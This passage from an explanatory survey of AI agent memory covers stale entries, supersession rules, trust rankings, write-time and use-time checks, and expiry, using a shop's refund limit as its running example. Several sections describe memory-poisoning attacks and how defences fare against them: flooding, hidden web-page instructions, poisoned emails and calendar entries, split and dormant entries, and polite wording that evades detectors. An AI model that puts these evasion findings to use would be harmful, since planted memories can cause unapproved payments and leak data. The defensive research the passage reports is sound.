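Each policy fails in one case, and both failures end in the same unapproved payment. If 95 percent of contradicting entries in ordinary use are genuine changes, "newest wins" is wrong about 5 percent of them and "established wins" is wrong about 95 percent. These rates are a poor guide to what happens during an attack, because the attacker chooses how many entries to plant and which facts to target.

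Always using the lower limit would give the right result in both cases, but only because the genuine change was a reduction. This rule would block a genuine increase, and it wouldn't help with an entry such as a supplier's bank account number, where neither value is more cautious.

The system needs to check whether the author of the new entry was entitled to change the limit. It could then accept the refunds team's entry and reject the outsider's. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, counts it as a separate kind of failure when a system lets a memory override a source with more authority, whether or not the memory is accurate.

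Knowing where the old entry came from is not enough to choose between it and the new evidence, because a memory's link to its source can stay correct after a newer record has replaced that source (*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, 2026). For example, the $500 entry may link correctly to a policy that the refunds team withdrew last month.

### What caution costs

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* measured both sides of this choice in its simulation of an attacker flooding a memory store. The system holds a probability for each possible value of a fact, and every new claim has a reliability r between 0 and 1:

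r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording therefore can't raise a claim above the limit set by its source. When there are two possible values, a claim multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). For a source with a trust of 0.2, this factor is 0.25, so the claim makes the system less likely to believe the value it supports. Repeating the claim 50 times lowers the odds further, which is why the flood failed.

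In the simulation, a single false entry made the "newest wins" rule fail in every trial. A majority vote with four true entries still gave the right answer when there were three false entries, but not when there were ten.

The cap limits true corrections from low-trust sources as much as it limits false ones. When genuine corrections came through a source with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy was 100 percent without the cap and 54 percent with it. In the scenarios with the most conflicting evidence, accuracy with the cap was 21 percent. The cap therefore replaced errors on planted changes with errors on genuine ones, as "established wins" does in the refund table.

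Judging trust by wording alone would avoid that drawback but would be easy to exploit. The system gave false claims written in an authoritative style an average reliability of 0.96, though those claims were written for the paper to demonstrate this weakness. The cap also failed when the attacker's claim passed through a trusted tool and took on that tool's trust level, and the attack then succeeded every time.

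### Changes that nobody announces

The two entries in the refund example visibly disagree, but new information often makes an old entry wrong without mentioning it. Chao and colleagues built STALE to test such cases. In their example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest going to work by bike.

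Their definition requires that the new message, combined with common knowledge, imply that an earlier belief no longer holds, and that nobody in the conversation has explicitly withdrawn that belief. The conflict is direct when both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities at a new apartment in Portland. It is propagated when the new message changes one fact and thereby undermines another, as with the broken leg and the commute.

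The shop could face a propagated conflict over its rule against issuing refunds between 11 p.m. and midnight. If the rule exists because of the payment system's nightly update, a message that the shop has changed payment systems may mean the rule is no longer needed, even if the message doesn't mention refunds.

STALE has 400 scenarios. Language models generated them, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages sits among unrelated conversations, with up to 150,000 tokens of text in total (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers then probe the system in three ways:

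- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A question with a false premise takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commute plan, mentions neither message but depends on the change.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses for four of the models.

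| Model | Direct conflict: question / false premise / request | Propagated conflict: question / false premise / request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |

Even the best model often recognised a change when asked about it but then accepted a question that assumed the old information still held. This matters because people often build outdated assumptions into their requests, as when a customer asks the shop to "process this under the $500 rule" after that rule has changed.

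Chao and colleagues tested no Claude models, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores therefore don't show how well later models such as GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would do. The changes in all 400 scenarios are also genuine, so the benchmark does not penalise a system for accepting every new message.

### Retrieving an update without using it

Adding a memory system did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested five existing systems, each with GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem, at 17.8 percent, scored higher than the model alone.

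LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct questions. But it ranked the old evidence first 88.2 percent of the time, and the new evidence first only 5.2 percent of the time. Even when the new evidence was among the results, the model got 56 percent of the direct questions wrong, and 99 percent of the questions with a false premise.

LightMem almost always missed the conflict when it saved the new evidence. At that point it looks up the three most closely related entries, which included the old evidence in 60.5 percent of cases. It marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries for updating, so it caught the conflict in roughly 2 percent of all cases. Otherwise, both entries stayed in memory, and the model had to choose between them each time someone asked a question.

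Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested how an old entry affects a model's answer when the current one is also present. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any earlier one it contradicted. When the four included the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B. In every error, the model gave the outdated answer.

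This suggests that a system should withhold an entry from the model once it knows the entry is outdated. But the test also shows how hard it is to judge a model's caution. The benchmark's facts are invented, and many of its updates contradict general knowledge. For example, an older statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one names Thomas Kyd. The prompt told the models to accept the newer statement, so "Beaumarchais" counted as an error, though it would have been the right answer if an outsider had planted the statement about Kyd.

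### Deciding when the evidence arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, resolves the conflict when it saves new evidence, so the model doesn't have to do so for every question. It first extracts any changes a new session implies. It then collects the old entries those changes might affect, including entries on the same subject, entries on subjects that depend on it, and a few others from the rest of the store.

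A language model reviews each of these old entries and decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark it as unknown. If an entry no longer holds and nothing has replaced it, the "unknown" mark stops CUPMEM from falling back on the old value. When answering a question, CUPMEM treats only active entries as current, but it can still use stale ones as history. If the question assumes something that CUPMEM has marked as stale, CUPMEM rejects the assumption before answering.

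With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The largest gains were on questions with a false premise, where the score rose from zero to 78 percent for direct conflicts and 75 percent for propagated ones. CUPMEM was less successful at applying a change to an ordinary request, scoring 32 and 43 percent. With no memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 and 55 percent on those requests, so deciding early did not fully make up for a weaker model.

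These results do not cover false updates. CUPMEM retires old entries when new evidence contradicts them, which an outsider could exploit by planting false evidence. If it accepted a planted $500 limit, it would mark the correct $100 limit as stale and reject a customer's accurate assumption that the limit was still $100. A stale mark can also become outdated, since the user's leg will heal and they may cycle to work again.

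### Following the consequences of a change

Some entries exist only because of others. The shop's assistant might have concluded from the $500 limit that most shoe refunds don't need a manager, saved that as a note, and then used the note to plan how to clear the day's refund requests. Replacing the limit doesn't remove the note or the plan from storage, and both can still affect what the assistant does.

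Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that follows these links. It stores entries in a graph, in which an arrow marked "supports" or "used by" shows that one entry depends on another. When new evidence arrives, a language model identifies the entries that it directly replaces. The system then follows the arrows outward from those entries and gives each one it reaches a new status:

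| Entry | Link to the previous entry | Status after the limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $500 need no approval | None: the new limit replaces it | Superseded |
| Most shoe refunds need no manager | The old limit supports it | Needs verification |
| Plan for clearing the day's requests | It used the note on shoe refunds | Historical only |
| Refund requests need an order number | None | Active |

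The order-number rule is worded similarly to the old entry, but it stays active because it doesn't depend on the limit. A system that retired entries by similarity might have retired it too. PACMI keeps the text of every entry, so it can still answer questions about the past.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative, which was modelled on the A-MEM memory system. PACMI's entire advantage over that alternative came from questions with a false premise. Without the step that checks for false premises, PACMI's errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50.

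Following the links mattered less. With link-following turned off, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The effect may have been smaller because each case had only six old memories. The model saw up to five entries at a time, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. Links may matter more in a store with thousands of entries, but the researchers did not test one.

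The benchmark also supplied the links. In a real memory store, the assistant would have to record which entries it used to write each new one, or infer the links later. Wang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

The benchmark did not test false updates, because the one new item in every case was a real change. A false update could do more damage in PACMI than in a simple list of entries, because the system would also downgrade accurate notes that depended on the correct limit.

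### Two dates for every fact

A system that overwrites an old entry can lose information it needs to answer questions about the past. In the PACMI tests, a method that had a language model rewrite outdated memories answered only 42 of 100 such questions correctly. But a system that keeps every version needs a way to tell when each one applied.

Databases have long handled this by keeping two timelines. *Valid time* is the period in which a fact was true, and *transaction time* is the period in which the database held it as its current record. Suppose the refunds team lowers the limit from $500 to $100 on 1 September, but nobody tells the assistant until 10 September. On 5 September, the assistant pays a $300 refund without approval. A ledger with both timelines can show that the limit was $100 that day but the assistant's record still listed it as $500. A manager can then see that the late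 notice caused the mistake.

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes how updates work in such a ledger. The database records when the old version stopped being current and creates a new version that starts at that moment, without deleting anything. *ECHO* (2026) also gives each version a status, such as active, superseded, revoked or unresolved.

The dates help a system recognise a real contradiction. According to *TOKI* (2026), two facts contradict each other if they give different values for the same property of the same thing, and the periods they are meant to cover overlap. A $500 limit for August and a $100 limit for September therefore don't conflict. In the paper's example, a patient's record lists penicillin from March, and then someone enters amoxicillin on 15 April. A system can tell from the ledger that the two entries conflict over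 the same period, but not which drug the patient should be taking.

To choose between an old entry and new evidence, the system needs a supersession rule. MemStrata, a commercial memory product, uses a simple one. It breaks each fact into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "refunds", "limit without approval" and "$500". A new fact replaces an old one if it has the same subject and relation but a different value.

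*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports that MemStrata answered 95 to 100 percent of questions correctly on four small tests of changing software facts, compared with 20 to 47 percent for ordinary retrieval. When the systems had to answer every question, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15 to 40 percent of the time, and MemStrata did so at most 3 percent of the time. These are the vendor's own figures, as Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata.

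The tests suited the rule because each one stored an old value and then a new one in nearly identical sentences, and the new value was always correct. Yadav acknowledges that conflicts in ordinary prose are harder because the system must first extract the facts. The rule as he describes it also does not check who supplied the new value, so a planted $500 limit would immediately replace the correct one.

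*DuplexLedger* (2026), which concerns agents that hold spoken conversations, uses a stricter rule. A later statement on the same subject replaces an active entry only if the system classifies it as an update and its score passes a set threshold. This should stop a passing remark from overwriting a fact, but it would stop a well-worded lie only if the score reflected whether the speaker was entitled to make the change.

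### When the system can't match the entries

A rule that new entries replace old ones also depends on the assistant recognising when two entries concern the same thing. If it files the old limit under "refund limit" and the new one under "approval threshold for returns", both remain active.

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, simulated 1,200 requests to an assistant that remembers facts about people and projects, and checked what the memory system gave the model before it answered. None of the model's inputs contained an outdated value when every revision was labeled correctly, but 70.3 percent did when the system ignored the labels.

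The researchers then introduced labelling errors. When the system failed to match 5 percent of the revisions to the facts they replaced, 10 percent of requests received an outdated value. When it failed to match 20 percent, 37 percent of requests did. The opposite mistake is to file a new fact under the wrong label, where it replaces something that is still true. When the system did this 5 percent of the time, it lost the current value for 6.1 percent of requests.

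Language models were not reliable enough to fix this. On the simulated data, they usually found the right label but occasionally merged separate facts, and they did worse than a simple rule-based program. On LongMemEval, which uses longer and more varied conversations, they matched at most 6.2 percent of revisions to the facts being replaced. The near-perfect scores for supersession are therefore much less impressive, because most of the difficulty is in this matching, which is largely done in advance in the simpler tests.

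Some products also fail to retire an old rule after its owner has replaced it. LangMem's documentation describes a memory manager that updates or removes outdated memories. According to *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), the manager overwrote the old rule in only some of the scenarios tested. Most of the tested scenarios involved an organisation revoking one policy and replacing it with another.

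Updates can also arrive in the wrong order. Deng and Sinchaisri found that when 30 percent of the sequences arrived out of order, the share of inputs with the right value and no errors fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the updates by their stated times reversed the drop. But an attacker may be able to choose the time stated in a planted entry. The time the database received the entry is harder to fake, but sorting by that time would leave late updates in the wrong order. Deng and Sinchaisri tested labelling and timing errors in genuine revisions, not false updates from an attacker.

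### Who may change which entry

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns a trust level to each source: 3 for the user's messages, tool results and code changes, 2 for documents, and 1 for the assistant's own statements. A new value replaces the current one only if its source is trusted at least as much as the current value's source. Otherwise, the system stores the new value as disputed and doesn't show it to the model.

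Their tests included false updates, unlike those of CUPMEM, PACMI and MemStrata. In simulated coding projects, 67 questions concerned facts that the user had stated and that an old document or the assistant's own guess later contradicted. The system answered 62 correctly, while a model that received the whole history answered 31. On all the questions in a second set of projects, which the researchers had not used during development, the system scored 88.2 percent and the model with the whole history scored 83.3 percent.

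These false updates were honest mistakes, not attacks, and came only from sources that the system ranks below the user. Islam and colleagues wrote both the system and the test, and they acknowledge that the test shows whether a memory follows their ranking, not whether the ranking is right.

Ranking entries by trust level can preserve old errors and let in new ones. A newer, correct document can't override an older statement from the user. If a manager once told the shop's assistant that the refund limit was $500, the refunds team's new policy document with a lower limit would become a disputed entry, and the assistant would keep paying $300 refunds. A wrong tool result does override the user's statement. If the software recorded a web forum as a tool result, a stranger's post would have the highest trust level.

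OpenAI's instruction hierarchy places tool output at the bottom for this reason. Each ranking makes sense for some tool output. A log showing that a database has moved to a new version is better evidence than a user's memory of the old one, while text from a public web page may come from anyone. A single trust level for all tool results can't account for that difference. The instruction telling coding agents to follow existing code has a similar weakness, because it gives one source precedence on every subject.

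Giving users the highest trust level also causes problems. It is reasonable to assume that a coding assistant's users know their own projects, but the shop's users are its customers, and one of them could say the limit is $500. Islam and colleagues keep each user's memories separate, so the claim wouldn't affect other customers, but it could still get that customer an unapproved refund.

Entitlement therefore has to depend on the subject, as in OpenAI's free-shipping example. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) moves towards this by limiting what a request to remember something can authorise. If a user asks the assistant to remember the signature settings from a document, those settings gain the user's authority, but only as the kind of entry the user asked for, so a request to save a preference can't turn a line in the document into a rule or a permission.

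This would stop a document from turning a customer's style preference into permission for a refund. It wouldn't help if a manager asked the assistant to save the refund rules from a document an outsider had altered. The false limit would be the kind of entry the manager requested, so it would gain the manager's authority. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, some researchers propose making an entry's influence on actions depend on a record of its source that a program can verify. The shop would still need a separate list of who may set refund limits, as it would with a digital signature.

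A convincing test of these methods would need both genuine changes and attacks, because "newest wins" would do badly on the attacks and "established wins" on the genuine changes. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) describes such a test. Its training and test data start from 41 turns of a single conversation, to which the researchers added other turns, including 15 percent with outdated information and 15 percent with poisoned information. They score whether the system answers correctly and how often the memory it selects contains a poisoned entry.

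## Checking entries when they are written and before they are used

Rules for replacing an old entry help only once a newer one arrives. If nobody tells the shop's assistant that the refund limit has dropped to $100, it has nothing to compare with the stored limit of $500, and only checking the stored entry itself can reveal the mistake.

A system can run such a check when it saves an entry or just before the model relies on it. A check at saving runs only once and can keep a planted entry out of every later session, but it can't catch later changes. The $500 limit would have passed an accurate check two years ago because it was true then. Checking before use can catch the change, but the assistant has to repeat the check for every refund.

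Repeated checks also give a planted entry more chances to get through. Suppose each check detects it nine times in ten. If the entry stays in the store after each rejection and the checks are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once in ten uses is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A system that checks entries before use therefore needs to correct or remove the ones it rejects.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters more to check entries when they are written or before they are used. Chao and colleagues argue that a memory system mainly needs to retire outdated entries reliably when it saves new ones. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) instead treats a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the live environment. The disagreement partly reflects whether the memory system receives notice of a change. In the STALE benchmark,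 every change appears in a conversation the memory system reads, so the system can act on it immediately. But code and company policies often change without any notice reaching the memory system.

Many systems do not separately check entries either when they are written or before they are used. The survey *Always-On Agents* found 87 works that touched on validating entries, but most did so only implicitly, by filtering search results.

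### A memory that cites its evidence

In January 2026, GitHub published *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, which describes a system that checks memories before using them. Copilot's coding agents share a memory store for each code repository. In GitHub's example, the code review agent sees a developer update the same version number in three files, one each for the client, server and documentation. The agent saves a memory that the three numbers must match, along with the reason and the exact line in each file.

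When another agent starts a session, Copilot adds the repository's most recent memories to its prompt. The prompt tells the agent to read the cited lines before it applies a memory. If the code contradicts the memory or a cited location no longer exists, the prompt encourages the agent to save a corrected version. If the code still supports the memory and the memory proves useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. GitHub's (2026) public preview also sets a 28-day limit on memories.

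GitHub considered a separate background service to resolve conflicts and remove outdated memories. It decided this would be complex and expensive at its scale, and that agents would still have to reconcile memories with the code when they read them. Checking a citation takes only a few file reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

The version-number memory is hard to check. If all three files contain v2.1.4, the agent can confirm that the numbers match, but not that they have to. If a developer later updates only one file, the code no longer fits the memory, and the agent could take this as a reason to correct the memory. GitHub expects it to flag the missing updates instead. To do that, the agent has to recognise that the memory is a rule rather than a description, which it can't determine from the cited lines alone.

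### What GitHub measured

To test the checks, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. It reports that "across all test cases" agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it did not publish the number of cases. The false memories were also relatively easy to catch. A memory that cited real code but drew a wrong conclusion from it would be harder to catch, and GitHub doesn't describe any case like that.

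GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it didn't. Feedback on the review agent's comments was 77 percent positive with memory and 75 percent positive without. GitHub reports that both differences were highly statistically significant.

These comparisons measure the effect of memory and checking together. GitHub reports no results for agents that had memories but didn't check the citations, so the gain of seven percentage points doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

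### Preferences and business rules

Copilot's method works only if something outside the memory store shows whether an entry is still correct. A description of code can be checked against the current code. Copilot also saves users' preferences, sometimes citing a quotation from the user, but a quotation shows only what the user wanted at the time. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot "uses its best judgment" about whether a preference still applies. The review agent doesn't use preferences.

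The shop's refund limit is easier to check than a preference if the entry cites the refunds team's policy document. The assistant can then open the original document, rather than a copy in a retrieval index, before it pays a $300 refund. No document supports the rule against refunds between 11 p.m. and midnight, so the assistant could only check it by asking a manager.

### When a check is worth its cost

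The value of a check depends on what the assistant is about to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a delivery address that an agent saved sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it to send routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

Let p be the chance that the address is wrong, θ the loss from using a wrong address, κ the cost of declining to send the parcel, and c the cost of a check that is always right. The expected cost is pθ if the agent sends the parcel without checking, c + pκ if it checks first, and κ if it declines. The table uses illustrative values of p = 0.1, κ = $5 and c = $1.

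| Choice | Documents worth $8 | Camera worth $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Send without checking | $0.80 | $200 |
| Check first | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Decline | $5 | $5 |

The agent should send the documents but check the address before sending the camera. If it can't check the address, it should decline to send the camera.

An unreliable check can be useless for a valuable item. If the check is right 95 percent of the time, the address still has about a 0.6 percent chance of being wrong after the check confirms it. For the camera, that is an expected loss of about $12, more than the cost of declining. The agent would decline whatever the check found, so it shouldn't spend a dollar on the check.

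Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a program that makes these decisions before an agent acts. They tested it on 640 simulated cases, three times each, and compared it with simpler policies, including a fixed policy that received the same information.

| Policy | Harmful approvals | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
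| Fixed policy | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Checking everything still let harmful actions through, probably because some facts in the tests couldn't be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard had no harmful approvals and spent about a third less on checks than the fixed policy. Its rate on a separate measure, which the paper calls raw harm, was 7.0 percent, so the lack of harmful approvals doesn't mean it prevented all harm.

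### Agents that check the wrong entries

An agent with a limited number of checks may not choose the ones that matter. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, six one-line memories about a business and let each model open the sources for only two of them. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company must not use it again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn that ban.

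When the memory mentioned a ban that had since been withdrawn, the agents chose to open its source in only 32 of 150 runs, compared with about two-thirds of runs when the memory mentioned no ban. They followed the withdrawn ban in 116 of the 150 runs. In the 32 runs where they opened the source, their decision always matched the current record.

When the experimenters reserved one of the two checks for the outdated memory, the number of decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. A working system wouldn't know which memory was outdated, so another experiment used a general instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action, which produced a gain of 89 percentage points. However, the instruction suited the test because the outdated memory prohibited the most tempting action. The shop's refund line grants permission, so the same instruction might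 direct checks away from it.

### Warnings when the source changes

A system can save effort by looking for changes in the source instead of checking every entry before every use. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a drift detector that does this for a multiplayer game with 108,000 lines of code. The project has 34 documents that explain parts of the game to coding agents, and a map that links each part to its code files. At the start of a session, the detector compares recent commits with the map. If code has changed and its document hasn't, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context.

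Outdated documents were the project's main source of failure. One still described an old way of storing characters' combat statistics, so an agent connected the damage calculations to code that the project had already replaced. The agent's code looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing. Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week, including a longer review every two weeks.

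The detector checks whether files have changed, not what they contain. It raises a false alarm when a code change leaves the document accurate, and it misses an error when someone edits the document incorrectly. Vasilopoulos leaves detecting contradictions in meaning to future work. The evidence comes from one developer's experience on one project, without a controlled test of the detector.

The shop could use the same idea for its refund limit by linking the stored line to the policy document and warning the assistant whenever the document changes. This wouldn't catch a planted line that isn't linked to any document.

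### Scoring the risk of a new memory

To keep planted entries out, the security company Forcepoint proposes giving each new memory a risk score before saving it. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, uses the example of a web page with hidden text telling an assistant to remember a fake company as the official provider for emergency travel bookings. The system would store the claim with its source, its date, its scores and whether the user had confirmed it. It would then consider five signals:

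| Signal | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|
| Source | Low risk for official documents, medium for workplace chat, high for an unknown web page |
| Wording meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on" | +30 |
| A contact, company or web domain that is new to the organisation | +30 |
| A contradiction with a stored memory | +40, and the system waits for the user's confirmation |
| A change to a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions | +20 |

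If the system counts refund rules as payment instructions, a forum post that raises the stored refund limit from $100 to $500 would get 60 points for contradicting the stored entry and involving a sensitive subject. A genuine reduction from $500 to $100 would get the same score. Only the source distinguishes the two changes, and Faizan gives no point values for sources.

Whoever confirms the memory then makes the decision. For the shop's assistant, "the user" is a customer, so the shop would have to send the question to the refunds team instead.

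Forcepoint reports no measured results. Faizan's sample program, which he describes as a proof of concept, uses simpler rules. It gives a memory 25 points if nobody has confirmed it and 25 more for each of four word patterns it contains, and it blocks any memory that scores 50 or more. It would block an unconfirmed memory that contains the word "booking" but allow "Refunds up to $500 need no approval", which matches none of the patterns.

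### Trust scores that reject too much or too little

Sunil and colleagues tested a scoring system on their hospital-records agent. Genuine entries protected the agent less when it retrieved more memories at a time. When it retrieved ten memories instead of three, the attack's success rate rose from 6 to 38 percent against GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 27 percent against Llama-3.1-8B.

One defence gives each new entry a trust score from 0 to 1. A model judges whether the agent's work was safe, relevant and correct, and a program looks for suspicious phrases such as "Refer X to Y". The system saves only entries with high scores. It also lowers scores as entries age, so older ones eventually drop out of searches.

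Sunil and colleagues tested the defence on 101 misleading questions, once with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it checked, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those were poisoned.

A different threshold wouldn't have fixed the Gemini result, because every accepted entry, poisoned or harmless, scored 1.0, and every rejected one scored 0.40 or less. In each run, the same model served as both the agent and its guard, so planted text that misled the agent could also mislead the guard.

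The test also gave the defence an advantage, because the trust score partly depended on the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital system wouldn't have. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing claims with a database that nobody can alter, which would resemble Copilot's check against the code.

### Entries that look harmless at first

Gao and colleagues compared a dozen defences on 1,227 cases with ten models. Some cases contained a single false entry, such as a claim that a company's software had moved to the attacker's web address. In others, the attacker split a false claim into several harmless-looking entries. The rest contained dormant entries, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address.

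The table shows how often the model gave the response the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct entry | Split entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing time | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Another model's judgement at writing time | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| The trust score from Sunil and colleagues | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
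| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented about 90 percent of the harm from direct entries, but only 56 percent from split entries and 64 percent from dormant ones. Gao and colleagues explain this by saying that such entries become harmful only later, but that fits split entries better than dormant ones. The instruction about the financial report is suspicious as soon as it arrives, and a better check could reject it then.

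Ranking memories by the reliability of their sources did little against direct entries but reduced the success of split ones by two-thirds. A split attack usually needs the search to return several of its entries together, so keeping some out of the results can stop it. The combined defence, which used source reliability at retrieval and checks at writing time, did best overall. With it, the models still answered 93.8 percent of ordinary tasks correctly, compared with 94.4 percent without a defence.

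The trust score from Sunil and colleagues also worked better in this test than in their own, with 93.0 percent of ordinary tasks answered correctly, so its earlier failures may have come from the settings and models in those two runs.

### Stricter rules about what to save

Torres and colleagues developed a defence called AM-Sentry against their GhostWriter attack, which plants entries through emails and calendar invitations. AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness for saving memories and an optional check on memories after a search.

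At the least strict level, a model decides only whether a memory would be useful. At the middle level, it rates the memory's usefulness u, reliability r, origin o and type t from 0 to 1. The system saves the memory if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

The type score is 1 for instructions, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for facts, so a fact always meets the second condition, even if it comes from an unknown source. If the model classified the false refund limit as an essential fact, the system would save it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system still saved 70 to 84 percent of planted entries at this level.

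The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the planted text has manipulated the first. This level let an average of 15 percent of planted entries into memory with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77 percent with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the screen that runs after the search reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12 percent for the three stronger models and to 20 percent for Llama.

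These results are for planted entries written as polite statements, which were harder to detect than commands. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85 percent of the commands but only 6 percent of the polite statements. Faizan's method of giving points for instruction-like wording would probably miss many of the same entries.

The protection made the agents slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested this with questions and tasks based on a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar events. With one of the memory systems, A-Mem, the strictest level of the screen lowered most models' scores for matching the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. Llama's score fell more because the model rejected many legitimate memories. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, so they didn't try to write entries that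 would pass the checklist.

The screen checks memories before use by comparing them with the user's request and other trusted information the system already has, so it wouldn't detect that the refunds team had lowered the limit unless someone had given the system the new policy.

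## When stored entries should expire

Checking an entry before use works only if the assistant runs the check and has something to compare the entry with. Expiry covers the entries that nobody checks by limiting in advance how long any entry stays in force, so an unnoticed mistake can't last indefinitely.

### Four rules for one refund limit

Suppose the assistant last saved the line "Refunds up to $500 need no approval" on 20 August, and the shop lowers its refund limit to $100 on 1 September.

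With a *fixed lifetime* of 28 days, the line expires on 17 September, so the assistant follows the wrong limit for 16 days. The line would have expired that day even if the limit had stayed the same.

With a *lifetime renewed by use*, every use restarts the 28 days. The shop handles refunds daily, so the wrong line never expires.

A *validity interval* is the period during which an entry applies, as distinct from the date someone wrote it. If the line says "valid until 31 August", it lapses on the right day. Ahmed and colleagues found that large models also apply a stated end date much more reliably than a document's date. But the refunds team can state an end date only if it knows one, and people writing a rule often don't know when it will change.

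With *event-triggered expiry*, the line lapses when a specified event occurs, such as the refunds team publishing a new policy. The wrong limit then lasts only until the notice arrives, but the system needs a record that the line depends on that policy. Yadav tested a supersession rule of this kind, in which a new value retires the old one. On his four tests of changing software facts, the rule left 20 to 31 facts active, while ordinary retrieval kept 40 to 60. On two other tests, the rule kept all 50 facts in one and all 100 in the other, which a fixed lifetime would eventually have deleted.

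### Choosing a lifetime

The following model is illustrative. Suppose that rules of a certain kind change on average once every two years, and that a change is equally likely on any day. The chance that a rule still holds t years after someone confirmed it is

P(still right) = e^(−0.5t)

This is about 96 percent after 28 days and 61 percent after a year. To keep it above 95 percent, someone has to recheck the rule about every 37 days. Other rates of change give very different intervals:

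| Average time between changes | Still right after 28 days | Still right after a year | Recheck interval to stay above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 2% | 5 days |
| 2 years | 96% | 61% | 37 days |
| 10 years | 99% | 90% | 187 days |

A single lifetime for a whole memory store will be too long for some entries and too short for others. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) criticises an earlier system, MemoryBank, for applying one forgetting curve to every memory. It also faults another system, Mem0, for having no expiry based on when events happen, and reports a staleness rate of 33 percent on the related test.

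The 37-day interval is for rechecking rules, not deleting them. At that age, 95 of every 100 such rules are still right, so deleting them all would discard 95 good rules along with 5 bad ones. By the earlier estimate from Hu and Ramachandran's results, a doubtful entry can be worth keeping until the chance that it is right falls to about 36 percent. In this model, that takes about two years.

The 95 percent threshold is arbitrary, and the shop could instead weigh the cost of rechecking against the cost of mistakes. Let c be the cost of a recheck, n the number of refunds a year that a wrong limit would affect, L the average loss on each, and λ the number of changes a year. If the shop rechecks every T years, its yearly cost is roughly

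c/T + nLλT/2

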